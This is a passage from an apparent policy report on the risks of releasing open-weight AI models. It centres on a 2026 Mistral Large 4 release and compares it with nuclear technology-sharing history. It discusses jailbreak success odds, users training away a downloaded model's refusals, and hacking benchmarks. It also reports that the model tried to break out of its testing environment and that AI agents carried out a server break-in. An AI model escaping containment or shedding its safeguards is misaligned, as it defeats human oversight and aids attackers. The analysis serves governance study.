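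A developer can publish a model and still earn revenue from it. Large 4's licence lets users retrain the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The company released the previous version, Large 3, under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Mistral AI's announcement at the time. The new terms protect Mistral from rival cloud companies, but they don't stop criminals, who can simply ignore them.

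### What publication makes irreversible

Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral monitors access and automatically blocks malicious requests when customers use Large 4 through its servers. These protections don't carry over to copies hosted elsewhere, and the Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) notes Mistral's warning that anyone who hosts the model must build replacements. Attackers who host it won't build them, though businesses probably will.

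Users can also train away the model's refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights. Mistral can't undo this because it can't see who is running a copy or switch the copy off. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but the old one will remain in circulation. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Stock as saying of a published model, "It's impossible to contain access", which he meant as a selling point.

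Hardware is the main remaining barrier. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more hardware than a home computer has, but a criminal group with some money could rent it.

Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of harmful requests, the highest rate among open models. News.at describes these as requests about cyberattacks, while the Russian report gives the figure as an average over three tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm) that cover many kinds of harm. The Russian account is more specific and probably right. Either way, about one harmful request in 29 gets through. If an attacker tried 20 versions of a request, each with an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. In practice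 the attempts wouldn't be independent, but someone who holds the weights can make as many as they like without risking an account ban.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as harmful. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral says Large 4 solved 93 per cent of the 40 security-competition challenges in Cybench, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral is right that defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real, but an attacker may need the same exploit, and the model cannot reliably identify who is asking.

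### What openness is good for

In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to respond to a break-in on its servers by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused much of the work. The team switched to an open model from Z.ai, Nolan reports. A company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for a foreign developer to approve its account, which is one of the better arguments for having a capable open model available.

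Open weights also help researchers. Nobody can withhold a model that testers have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, and the White House could hold back other models for a few weeks. Researchers can also examine an open model's internal workings, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily.

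Outside scrutiny could also show whether a model deserves trust. Stock warns that a developer could adjust a model to leak secrets from its users' systems, and he questions whether companies should rely on Chinese models. He describes a possibility, not a known case, and the same suspicion could apply to a French model. Anyone can examine the open weights of either for such behaviour, though researchers can't yet guarantee that they would find it.

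A hospital or ministry can also keep a local copy in case access is cut off again. But scrutiny and local control don't reduce misuse by other people. When government testers found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards, the company could repair the safeguards for every user. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a downloaded model can warn careful users, but doing so may also tell attackers how to use it.

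### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October and planned to publish the weights on the 27th. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on the 29th, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Before then, the company gave cybersecurity firms and state authorities private access to a version with fewer restrictions so they could test its hacking abilities more thoroughly.

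Outside testing before release was better than none, but the public learned very little from it. Stanciuc notes that Mistral described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. She reports one request from them, for more control over the model's reasoning time, and Mistral responded by adding two faster modes. CNA reports that the testing helped improve performance. Neither reports a safety finding or says whether any government had the power to delay the release.

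According to Cybernews, Stock told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. Anyone who runs Large 4 as an agent will have to contain it too, and a more detailed account of the attempt would help them. news.at reports that Mistral acknowledges the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

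Some of the testing seems to have come after publication. The day after the release, LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, intended to test the model in depth. Mistral says ENISA is testing open and closed models for their cyber abilities, but it is unclear whether the agency had Large 4 in time to influence the decision to release it.

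EU law might have required more. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce the dangers of a model that poses "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that, under the code's safety chapter, these providers are meant to assess risks before a model goes on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards. The exemptions for freely licensed models don't apply to providers of systemic-risk models. Mistral doesn't say in its documents whether Large 4 is in this category.

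A trillion-parameter model trained on a 10-megawatt cluster would probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The cluster could run about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if each drew 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 19 days. Reaching 10^26, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer, would take over six months. These assumptions are rough, but they would have to be far off for the model to stay below the EU's threshold.

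### The record of other developers

Two voluntary agreements show some of what middle-power developers have promised. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish a framework for severe risks that defines an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep below that level. The EU code of practice followed in 2025 and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

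The table's entries on these agreements use the first published lists of signatories, from May 2024 and August 2025. Several of the models date from 2025 and may have successors. A dash means there is no firm evidence either way.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Safety policy | EU code | Seoul commitments | Independent safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, October 2026 | open, but hosting it for others needs a licence | refusal scores and a warning to self-hosters | signed | signed | unnamed governments had access, no results reported |
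| Cohere (Canada) | Command A, March 2025 | open for non-commercial use | frontier safety framework, 2025 | signed | signed | – |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | Apertus, September 2025 | open, with documented training data | – | not on first list | not on first list | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon-H1, May 2025 | open | – | not on first list | signed | – |
| G42 (UAE), with a university in Abu Dhabi | K2 Think, September 2025 | open | frontier safety framework, 2025 | not on first list | G42 signed | – |
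| LG, SK Telecom and Upstage (South Korea) | K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, around the start of 2026 | open | – | not on first list | not on first list, though Naver and Samsung signed | – |

The last column is the weakest. Mistral has an independent rating for an older model, which MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* grades "Very Good", the second-highest grade, on a benchmark of harmful requests in French. But the tested system included a filter on the model's answers, which a user who downloads only the weights can leave out. The rating is useful to a business that plans to install both the model and the filter, but it shows very little about what an attacker could do.

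SaferAI founder Siméon Campos says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that his risk-management organisation co-wrote G42's framework. SaferAI's help probably improved the policy, but as a co-author it isn't an independent judge of whether G42 follows it.

The gaps matter less for Apertus than for Mistral. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to give an attacker anything new. Its developers also publish far more about its training than Mistral does, so researchers can check what it learned from. Mistral has signed both agreements, and later the Paris declaration, yet it has released the model that most needs testing. The declaration's promise of shutdown mechanisms covers models under a developer's control, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies.

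### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same new abilities. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. That summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber tests and puts a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

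These estimates agree fairly well, given that they use different tests. They don't show whether the lag is still shrinking, because Barry's figure for a newer model is at the upper end of AISI's range. But AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

An average lag can also understate the gap on the hardest tasks. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine for running web programs, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 scored far lower, though it beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

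GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range with its safeguards off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model came out in early September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar ability will appear between early January and early April 2027, and its users will be able to switch off its safeguards themselves. Companies with old, unpatched systems have until then to replace those systems.

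### When a weaker release adds little

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. By this standard, Large 4 seems to have added little. In early October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the Large 4 preview at 50 on its index of cyber skills and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, at 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The published version of Large 4 reached 51. MiMo also cost $0.13 per task on the firm's general index, compared with $1.13 for the preview at list price, so an attacker choosing between them would probably take MiMo.

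The answer depends somewhat on the test. On one part of the index, in which a model must find, reproduce and repair real software flaws, the preview scored 82 per cent and MiMo 79. By Mistral's figures, the published version then scored 79 as well. Stock calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber work, and according to LeMagIT, revised tests by Artificial Analysis support the company's cybersecurity claims. If Stock is right, the argument that Large 4 adds nothing is wrong, at least for some kinds of attack. Mistral can't easily claim both that it leads the open models in cybersecurity and that its release made no difference.

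The argument would also fail if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. Stock himself suggests that future export controls might cover Chinese models. Existing copies would remain available but become outdated, and within a year a new release from Mistral could well be the strongest model available to attackers. A developer that relies on the marginal-risk argument therefore has to make it again for every release.

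Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the best one available. Together they raise the best available score by ten points, yet each could have kept a safety promise that covered only its own release.

A successful joint laboratory would be the clearest exception. If it published the weights of models two months behind the best closed ones, while the best Chinese open model was six months behind, attackers would get each new ability four months earlier. EFAI's pending choice of licence hardly matters while the laboratory is small, but it would matter a great deal if the laboratory came as close to the frontier as its supporters hope.

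### What the biology trial can and can't show

Biology is the other main worry about open models, because an attacker who used one to make a pathogen could do far more harm than a hacker. The marginal risk depends on whether a model helps people more than the internet already does. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

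Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI help doubled or halved the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. The result is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

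It is also out of date, because the participants used models from mid-2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated from outside data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones overall. If that is right, anyone could download models about as good as the ones in the trial by early 2026. By December 2026, the best open models would be comparable to closed ones from that spring or summer, about a year newer than those in the trial. Nobody has published a similar trial with models of that generation.

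AISI reports that models already outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The trial shows that such scores don't translate directly into success by beginners, who may not know what to ask or may lack manual skill. It didn't test trained biologists, who wouldn't have those difficulties. A government deciding whether to allow an open release would need a new trial with current models and more participants, including some with laboratory experience.

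### One mistaken release is enough

Even if most developers judge these risks well, the least careful one can decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each will act if they believe it would do more good than harm. The action then happens if just one of them thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others think it harmful. The more people who can act, the more likely one of them is to badly overestimate the benefits.

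If five developers can each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent 0.05 probability of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of at least one release is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226.

If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error in a decision, everyone faces a 22.6 per cent risk that at least one of them will err. If each developer makes four such decisions a year, the yearly risk rises to 64 per cent.

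A joint rule would lower the chance of a dangerous release. If the five agreed that none would publish without the approval of at least three, a dangerous release would require at least three of them to make a mistake, which would happen about 0.12 per cent of the time. But the rule would bind only those who signed it, and Chinese developers probably wouldn't sign. The table adds two developers outside the agreement with the same error rate.

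| Who decides | Chance of at least one mistaken release |
|---|---|
| One developer | 5% |
| Five developers, each alone | 22.6% |
| Five developers, by majority | 0.12% |
| Seven developers, each alone | 30.2% |
| Five by majority, and two outsiders alone | 9.9% |

Most of the remaining risk in the last row comes from the outsiders, but the agreement still cuts the total by about two-thirds. By the same calculation, separate national projects are the worst arrangement, because every new laboratory with its own release policy adds another chance of a mistake.

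As with votes on a training run, shared errors would weaken the rule. If all five developers always made the same mistake, the risk would be 5 per cent with or without the rule. A majority would also sometimes block a release that would have helped defenders, but this loss would be modest if the dangerous releases it stops would have caused serious harm.

The developers' disagreements probably reflect more than random error. Cybernews reports that after American executives warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed such arguments as self-serving. He may be right about some of the executives' motives. But if developers act separately, the one that takes the danger least seriously effectively sets the policy for all of them, and that developer will sometimes be wrong.

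A joint laboratory would replace several release decisions with one only if its members couldn't publish the model separately. If it licensed the weights to five member states, as the Oxford-led blueprint would allow, any one of them could publish or lose the model, whatever voting rule the founders had agreed. The 22.6 per cent risk that at least one would do so would then return.

Existing developers could adopt a release rule without building anything together. One version would let a member publish weights only if independent testers found the model no more dangerous than one already available for download. Testers would then have to verify the marginal-risk argument for each release, and small increases in risk could not add up to a large one. The rule would also prevent any member from leading the world in open models for cybersecurity, which Mistral is trying to do.

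## What shared nuclear programmes show

Shared nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a multinational AI laboratory. Since the 1940s, governments have shared nuclear technology partly to gain some control over how others used it, and researchers have had decades to study which countries acquired nuclear weapons.

### The bargain that AI researchers want to copy

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Klein and Patrick, who have examined this conditional access as a model for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) emphasises that the treaty contains the promises and a separate body, the International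 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks whether states keep them.

The IAEA dates from 1957 and has 178 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Its inspectors look for secret nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 countries. If the board thinks a state is breaking its agreements, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone itself.

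A more ambitious plan, the Baruch Plan, had already failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control nuclear raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning. It cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. China could make this complaint about any AI partnership in which the United States held most of the votes.

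### Britain's veto over the bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, and British scientists then joined the American bomb project. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian coordinated the work. The agreement required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else or passing information about it to a third party. Britain thus had a formal veto over the use of an American weapon, which no middle power has over an American AI model.

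Britain exercised this right on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, when its representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain was also fighting Japan and depended heavily on American money and supplies. There is no sign that ministers seriously considered refusing. A junior partner can evidently obtain a veto, but this case is poor evidence that it would be willing to use one.

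Britain's right to be asked didn't last long, partly because the agreement was secret. Congress knew almost nothing about it when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain. Britain gave up the right in January 1948. Members of a joint AI laboratory should therefore want their rights in a public treaty that legislatures have approved, even if the laboratory's work has to stay secret.

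Britain tested its own bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. It is hard to say how much the partnership sped up the British bomb, because British research was well under way by 1941 and might have succeeded without it. The American cut-off also gave ministers another reason to want their own weapon, much as the cut-off of June 2026 gave supporters of European AI models another reason to want those models.

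The British mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been giving secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He reached the United States in December 1943, moved to Los Alamos the following August, and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on British assurances about him. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed the American design.

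Klaus Fuchs, an unusually well-informed Soviet spy, joined the Manhattan Project through its partnership with Britain, and his case shows what can go wrong when partners accept one another's security clearances. But a purely American project would also have leaked, because two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were helping the Soviet Union.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the heavier and lighter atoms slightly, and a plant repeats this step in one machine after another. The process can produce fuel for power stations or, if continued much further, material for bombs.

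A working centrifuge design is valuable because the machines are hard to build. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), their metal cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep them from crashing. Iraq spent 1981 to 1991 trying several enrichment methods, including centrifuges, without success before it settled on another.

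Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment consortium, in May 1972. Although he had only a limited security clearance, he helped translate German documents about a newer centrifuge into Dutch in late 1974. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which European companies sold the parts.

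Khan could have taken the Dutch design even if the Netherlands had worked alone. Pooling made the theft worse by also giving him access to the more advanced German design, because the partners were exchanging documents and needed somebody to translate them. Pakistan built machines based on both.

According to Kroenig, Pakistan supplied sensitive nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002, with Khan's help. He considers this state policy by any reasonable definition, because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported it. Libya later gave up its programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The three Urenco governments had no say in any of these transfers, although all three recipients got technology that originated with their consortium.

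Pakistan needed more than the stolen designs. Between 1981 and 1986, China gave Pakistan a bomb design, enrichment technology and highly enriched uranium, and Chinese technicians stayed until an enrichment plant was running properly. Even so, Pakistan probably didn't assemble its first weapon until 1990, about fifteen years after Khan came home.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium set up in 1973, shared much less. Its members helped to pay for a plant in southern France and were entitled to some of the enriched uranium, but France kept the technology to itself. In 1975 Iran took over the place that Sweden had given up. Iran held an indirect stake of 10 per cent, through its 40 per cent share of a joint company with France that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. It also lent $1 billion towards construction.

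The arrangement protected the technology, since Iran is not known to have learned anything about enrichment from it. It was much less successful at giving Iran a secure supply of fuel. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and demanded its loan back, and France later refused to deliver enriched uranium. The two countries argued over the money until 1991.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that Iran can't depend on foreigners for fuel and must enrich its own. It did so with centrifuges derived from the Urenco designs, which it got through Pakistan. So withholding enrichment technology from a partner worked only while nobody else would supply it, and the refusal to deliver fuel gave Iran an argument for seeking it from others. A joint laboratory that offered some members access to a model without the weights would have the same weakness. If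 the host withheld access during a dispute, those members would have a stronger case for building or buying a model that nobody else could inspect.

### What the statistics add

Famous cases are a poor sample because few historians study partnerships that never lost anything. Political scientists have therefore compared all the countries that received nuclear help with those that didn't.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors, and he concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

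*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines the IAEA's own technical aid, the most widely available kind of nuclear help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, includes it among the studies that link such help to the spread of weapons. The link in this study is with help on the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment. This is awkward for the IAEA because its inspectors are supposed to prevent that spread. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, makes a related complaint that it isn't clear whether the agency should put technical assistance, safety or the prevention of military use first.

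Kroenig restricts his study to "sensitive" help, which means help with designing or building weapons, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or help with plants that could make such material. Enrichment plants count, and so do reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Ordinary reactors don't. His data cover every state from 1945 to 2000, and his method, a Cox proportional-hazards model, estimates the risk that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year:

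h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk, each x is a characteristic of the state, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic matters. For sensitive help, x is 1 if the state has ever received any and 0 otherwise. The model also includes wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, and its β for sensitive help is 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is 8.11, a state that has received help has about eight times the risk of an otherwise similar state, an increase of 711 per cent.

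The exact figure is unreliable. Its standard error implies a rough 95 per cent range from 2.3 to 28 times the risk. Nine states acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result remains statistically significant if any one of the three is left out, but not if any two are, as Kroenig acknowledges in a note. Of the twelve recipients he lists, eight had neither acquired a bomb by 2000 nor tested one by 2006.

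The list also excludes Khan's theft from Urenco, because no government intended it. Pakistan appears only as a recipient of French and Chinese help. Britain doesn't appear, although its scientists worked at Los Alamos. So the study provides evidence about deliberate transfers from one state to another, but very little about how often shared programmes lose secrets.

Kroenig also disagrees with Fuhrmann about reactors. He found that foreign help with building a reactor seemed to lower the risk of proliferation, significantly so in some versions of the test. He suggests that the NPT bargain may be working, with countries giving up the chance of a bomb in exchange for civilian technology. He and three other writers replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

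### Countries that already wanted the bomb

All these studies have a selection problem. A government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for nuclear help, so recipients may build bombs more often than other states even if the help makes no difference.

Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a bomb, and that three in ten of those build one whether or not they receive help. The other 80 never build one. Half of the 20 receive help, as do 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 recipients, 3 build a bomb, or 21 per cent. Of the 86 states that receive no help, 3 also build one, or 3.5 per cent. Recipients are about six times as likely to build a bomb even though the help has no effect, because the states that want a bomb are more likely to receive help.

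Comparing only the states that want a bomb removes the apparent effect, since 3 in 10 succeed in both groups. Kroenig ran a similar check on the 18 states that had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive help raised the risk of acquiring a bomb by 338 per cent, compared with 711 per cent in his original analysis. The drop suggests that part of the original effect came from selection. The remaining estimate is still large, but its range runs from barely any increase to 17 times the risk.

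His second check was matching, which compares recipients with the most similar states that received no help. Before matching, recipients were in a long-running rivalry with another state in 76 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 27 per cent for the other states. After matching, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent, and help appeared to multiply the risk by almost 13. But matching can't balance factors missing from the data, such as a prime minister's private wish for a bomb.

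Selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire weapons, but states that never wanted them would have found it easiest to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by using each state's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments. They still found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence that promises combined with inspections restrained states.

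The same problem would affect any judgement of a joint AI laboratory. The governments keenest to join would be those that most wanted a frontier model. If some of them later built their own, critics would blame the laboratory, though those governments might have built one without it.

### Why power stations rarely led to bombs

Miller asks whether countries with nuclear power stations have been more likely to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb, including Canada, Japan and both Germanys. Since 1954, 17 states have pursued one. Ten of them had a power programme at some point during that pursuit, but the power programme came first in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of those five, only Argentina already had a reactor running when its pursuit began, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build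 a bomb.

He finds no significant link between power programmes and either the pursuit of weapons or success in getting them. He says a power programme gives a country relevant skills but also brings two restraints.

The first is that a power programme attracts attention. A country with one buys equipment abroad, employs known scientists and usually accepts inspections, all of which foreign intelligence agencies can watch. Governments that wanted secrecy often had no power programme. Iraq built up its enrichment programme in the 1980s largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme there, and thought Iraq would need to get a reactor from abroad to have a bomb by the 1990s.

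The second is the cost of sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others had a lot to lose from a trade embargo. In the 1970s, American governments used this leverage to wholly or partly block sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to secure stricter safeguards.

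Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that physicists with foreign training and colleagues can also find work abroad. Cooperation on AI could likewise help a middle power train researchers but make it easier for them to leave.

| Study | What it examines | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | all civilian cooperation agreements | more weapons programmes and more bombs |
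| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid | fuel-cycle aid goes with more proliferation |
| Kroenig | sensitive help | 8.1 times the risk of getting a bomb, or 4.4 times among states with weapons programmes |
| Kroenig | help with building a reactor | lower risk, significant in some versions |
| Miller | having a power programme | no significant difference |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | joining the NPT | less pursuit of weapons |

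These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Except in Fuhrmann's result on harmless-looking help, the danger comes mostly from enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design. The closest AI equivalents are access to somebody else's model for a power station, and a laboratory that trains models and shares its weights and methods for an enrichment plant. Miller's results are therefore reassuring about access agreements, but they don't show that a joint laboratory would be safe if every member gets a copy of everything.

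His two restraints might still apply to a joint laboratory. Its staff, data centres and chip orders would be fairly easy to see, so a government that wanted to build a dangerous model in secret would do better to work alone. Dependence on American chips would also let the United States punish a member that misused the model, though governments are unlikely to welcome that as a safety feature.

### Sharing the product without the technique

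Partners in a nuclear programme can share the costs, the fuel and the right to inspect while only a few people know how the machines work. Eurodif did this by having France keep the technology to itself. Urenco has since moved towards the same model. Its centrifuges now come from Enrichment Technology Company, which it has owned jointly with the French nuclear industry since 2006. The company supplies centrifuges to plants in France and New Mexico as "black boxes". The plant's operator feeds in uranium, collects the product and watches the instruments, but may not open the machines or see the designs. Treaties between the governments protect the arrangement.

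France and the United States are weak tests of the black-box arrangement because both had nuclear weapons long before the centrifuges arrived. A black box also doesn't prevent misuse. An operator could rearrange the pipes between sealed centrifuges and keep passing uranium through them until it was suitable for a bomb, so inspectors still have to visit.

Secrecy can conflict with inspection. In 2004 Brazil put panels around centrifuges of its own design and argued with the IAEA for months about what inspectors could see. They settled on checks of the surrounding pipes and equipment. This was workable because inspectors can tell whether a plant is making bomb material by measuring the uranium, without knowing how the centrifuges work.

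A joint laboratory could copy this by installing its model in members' data centres on locked machines that hid the weights from the operators. Members would pay for the model, use it and have it inspected, while a small central staff kept the methods and the readable weights. If the machines could run without regular permission from the centre, the laboratory could not suddenly cut members off, but it also could not stop a member that misused the model. The founders would have to decide which danger worried them more.

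A black-box arrangement would protect a frontier model less well than it protects centrifuge technology. A kilogram of reactor fuel reveals very little about how to build an enrichment plant, but members with unlimited private use of a model could easily collect enough of its answers to train their own model on them, a technique called distillation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI is that a thief can copy a model's weights for almost nothing and use them almost at once. Anyone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build and run thousands of machines, and every bomb needs more material. The IAEA's rules assume 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium for a basic weapon. Khan's theft took about fifteen years to produce one. Nuclear history therefore probably understates the danger of sharing weights.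 It is a better guide to sharing methods, which also take equipment and skilled people to use.

AI models are also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which is usually below 5 per cent in reactor fuel and around 90 per cent in a bomb. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI model is suited to cyber defence or attack, because both require many of the same hacking skills.

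Belfield thinks AI controls could focus on chips as nuclear controls focus on uranium. He says each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He describes a proposal in which an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

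Chips are a less stable measure than uranium, though. The amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability. Belfield accepts that his plan would make less sense if methods improved a great deal, or if developers could train large models across many separate sites, as Project Tapestry is trying to do.

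Another problem, raised in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is that any international AI institution may take too long to set up. The NPT came into force 25 years after the first bomb, which was soon enough to matter because few countries could build a bomb in the meantime. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Even a treaty negotiated in three years would arrive after several generations of models had been published.

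The nuclear system also deals with governments, which owned or closely controlled nearly all the early programmes. In AI, private companies lead, and they employ foreigners, sell to customers in most of the world and can refuse to work for the state. An inspector would need the companies' cooperation or a government willing to compel it. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would use access to advanced chips as the incentive. A country could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

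That would give the agency a strong hold over France or Japan, which buy their chips abroad, but much less over the United States, where the leading chip designers are based. The IAEA relies on the Security Council for enforcement, and the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions. An AI agency built on the same lines could probably discipline a middle-power laboratory much more easily than it could stop a training run in California or Beijing.
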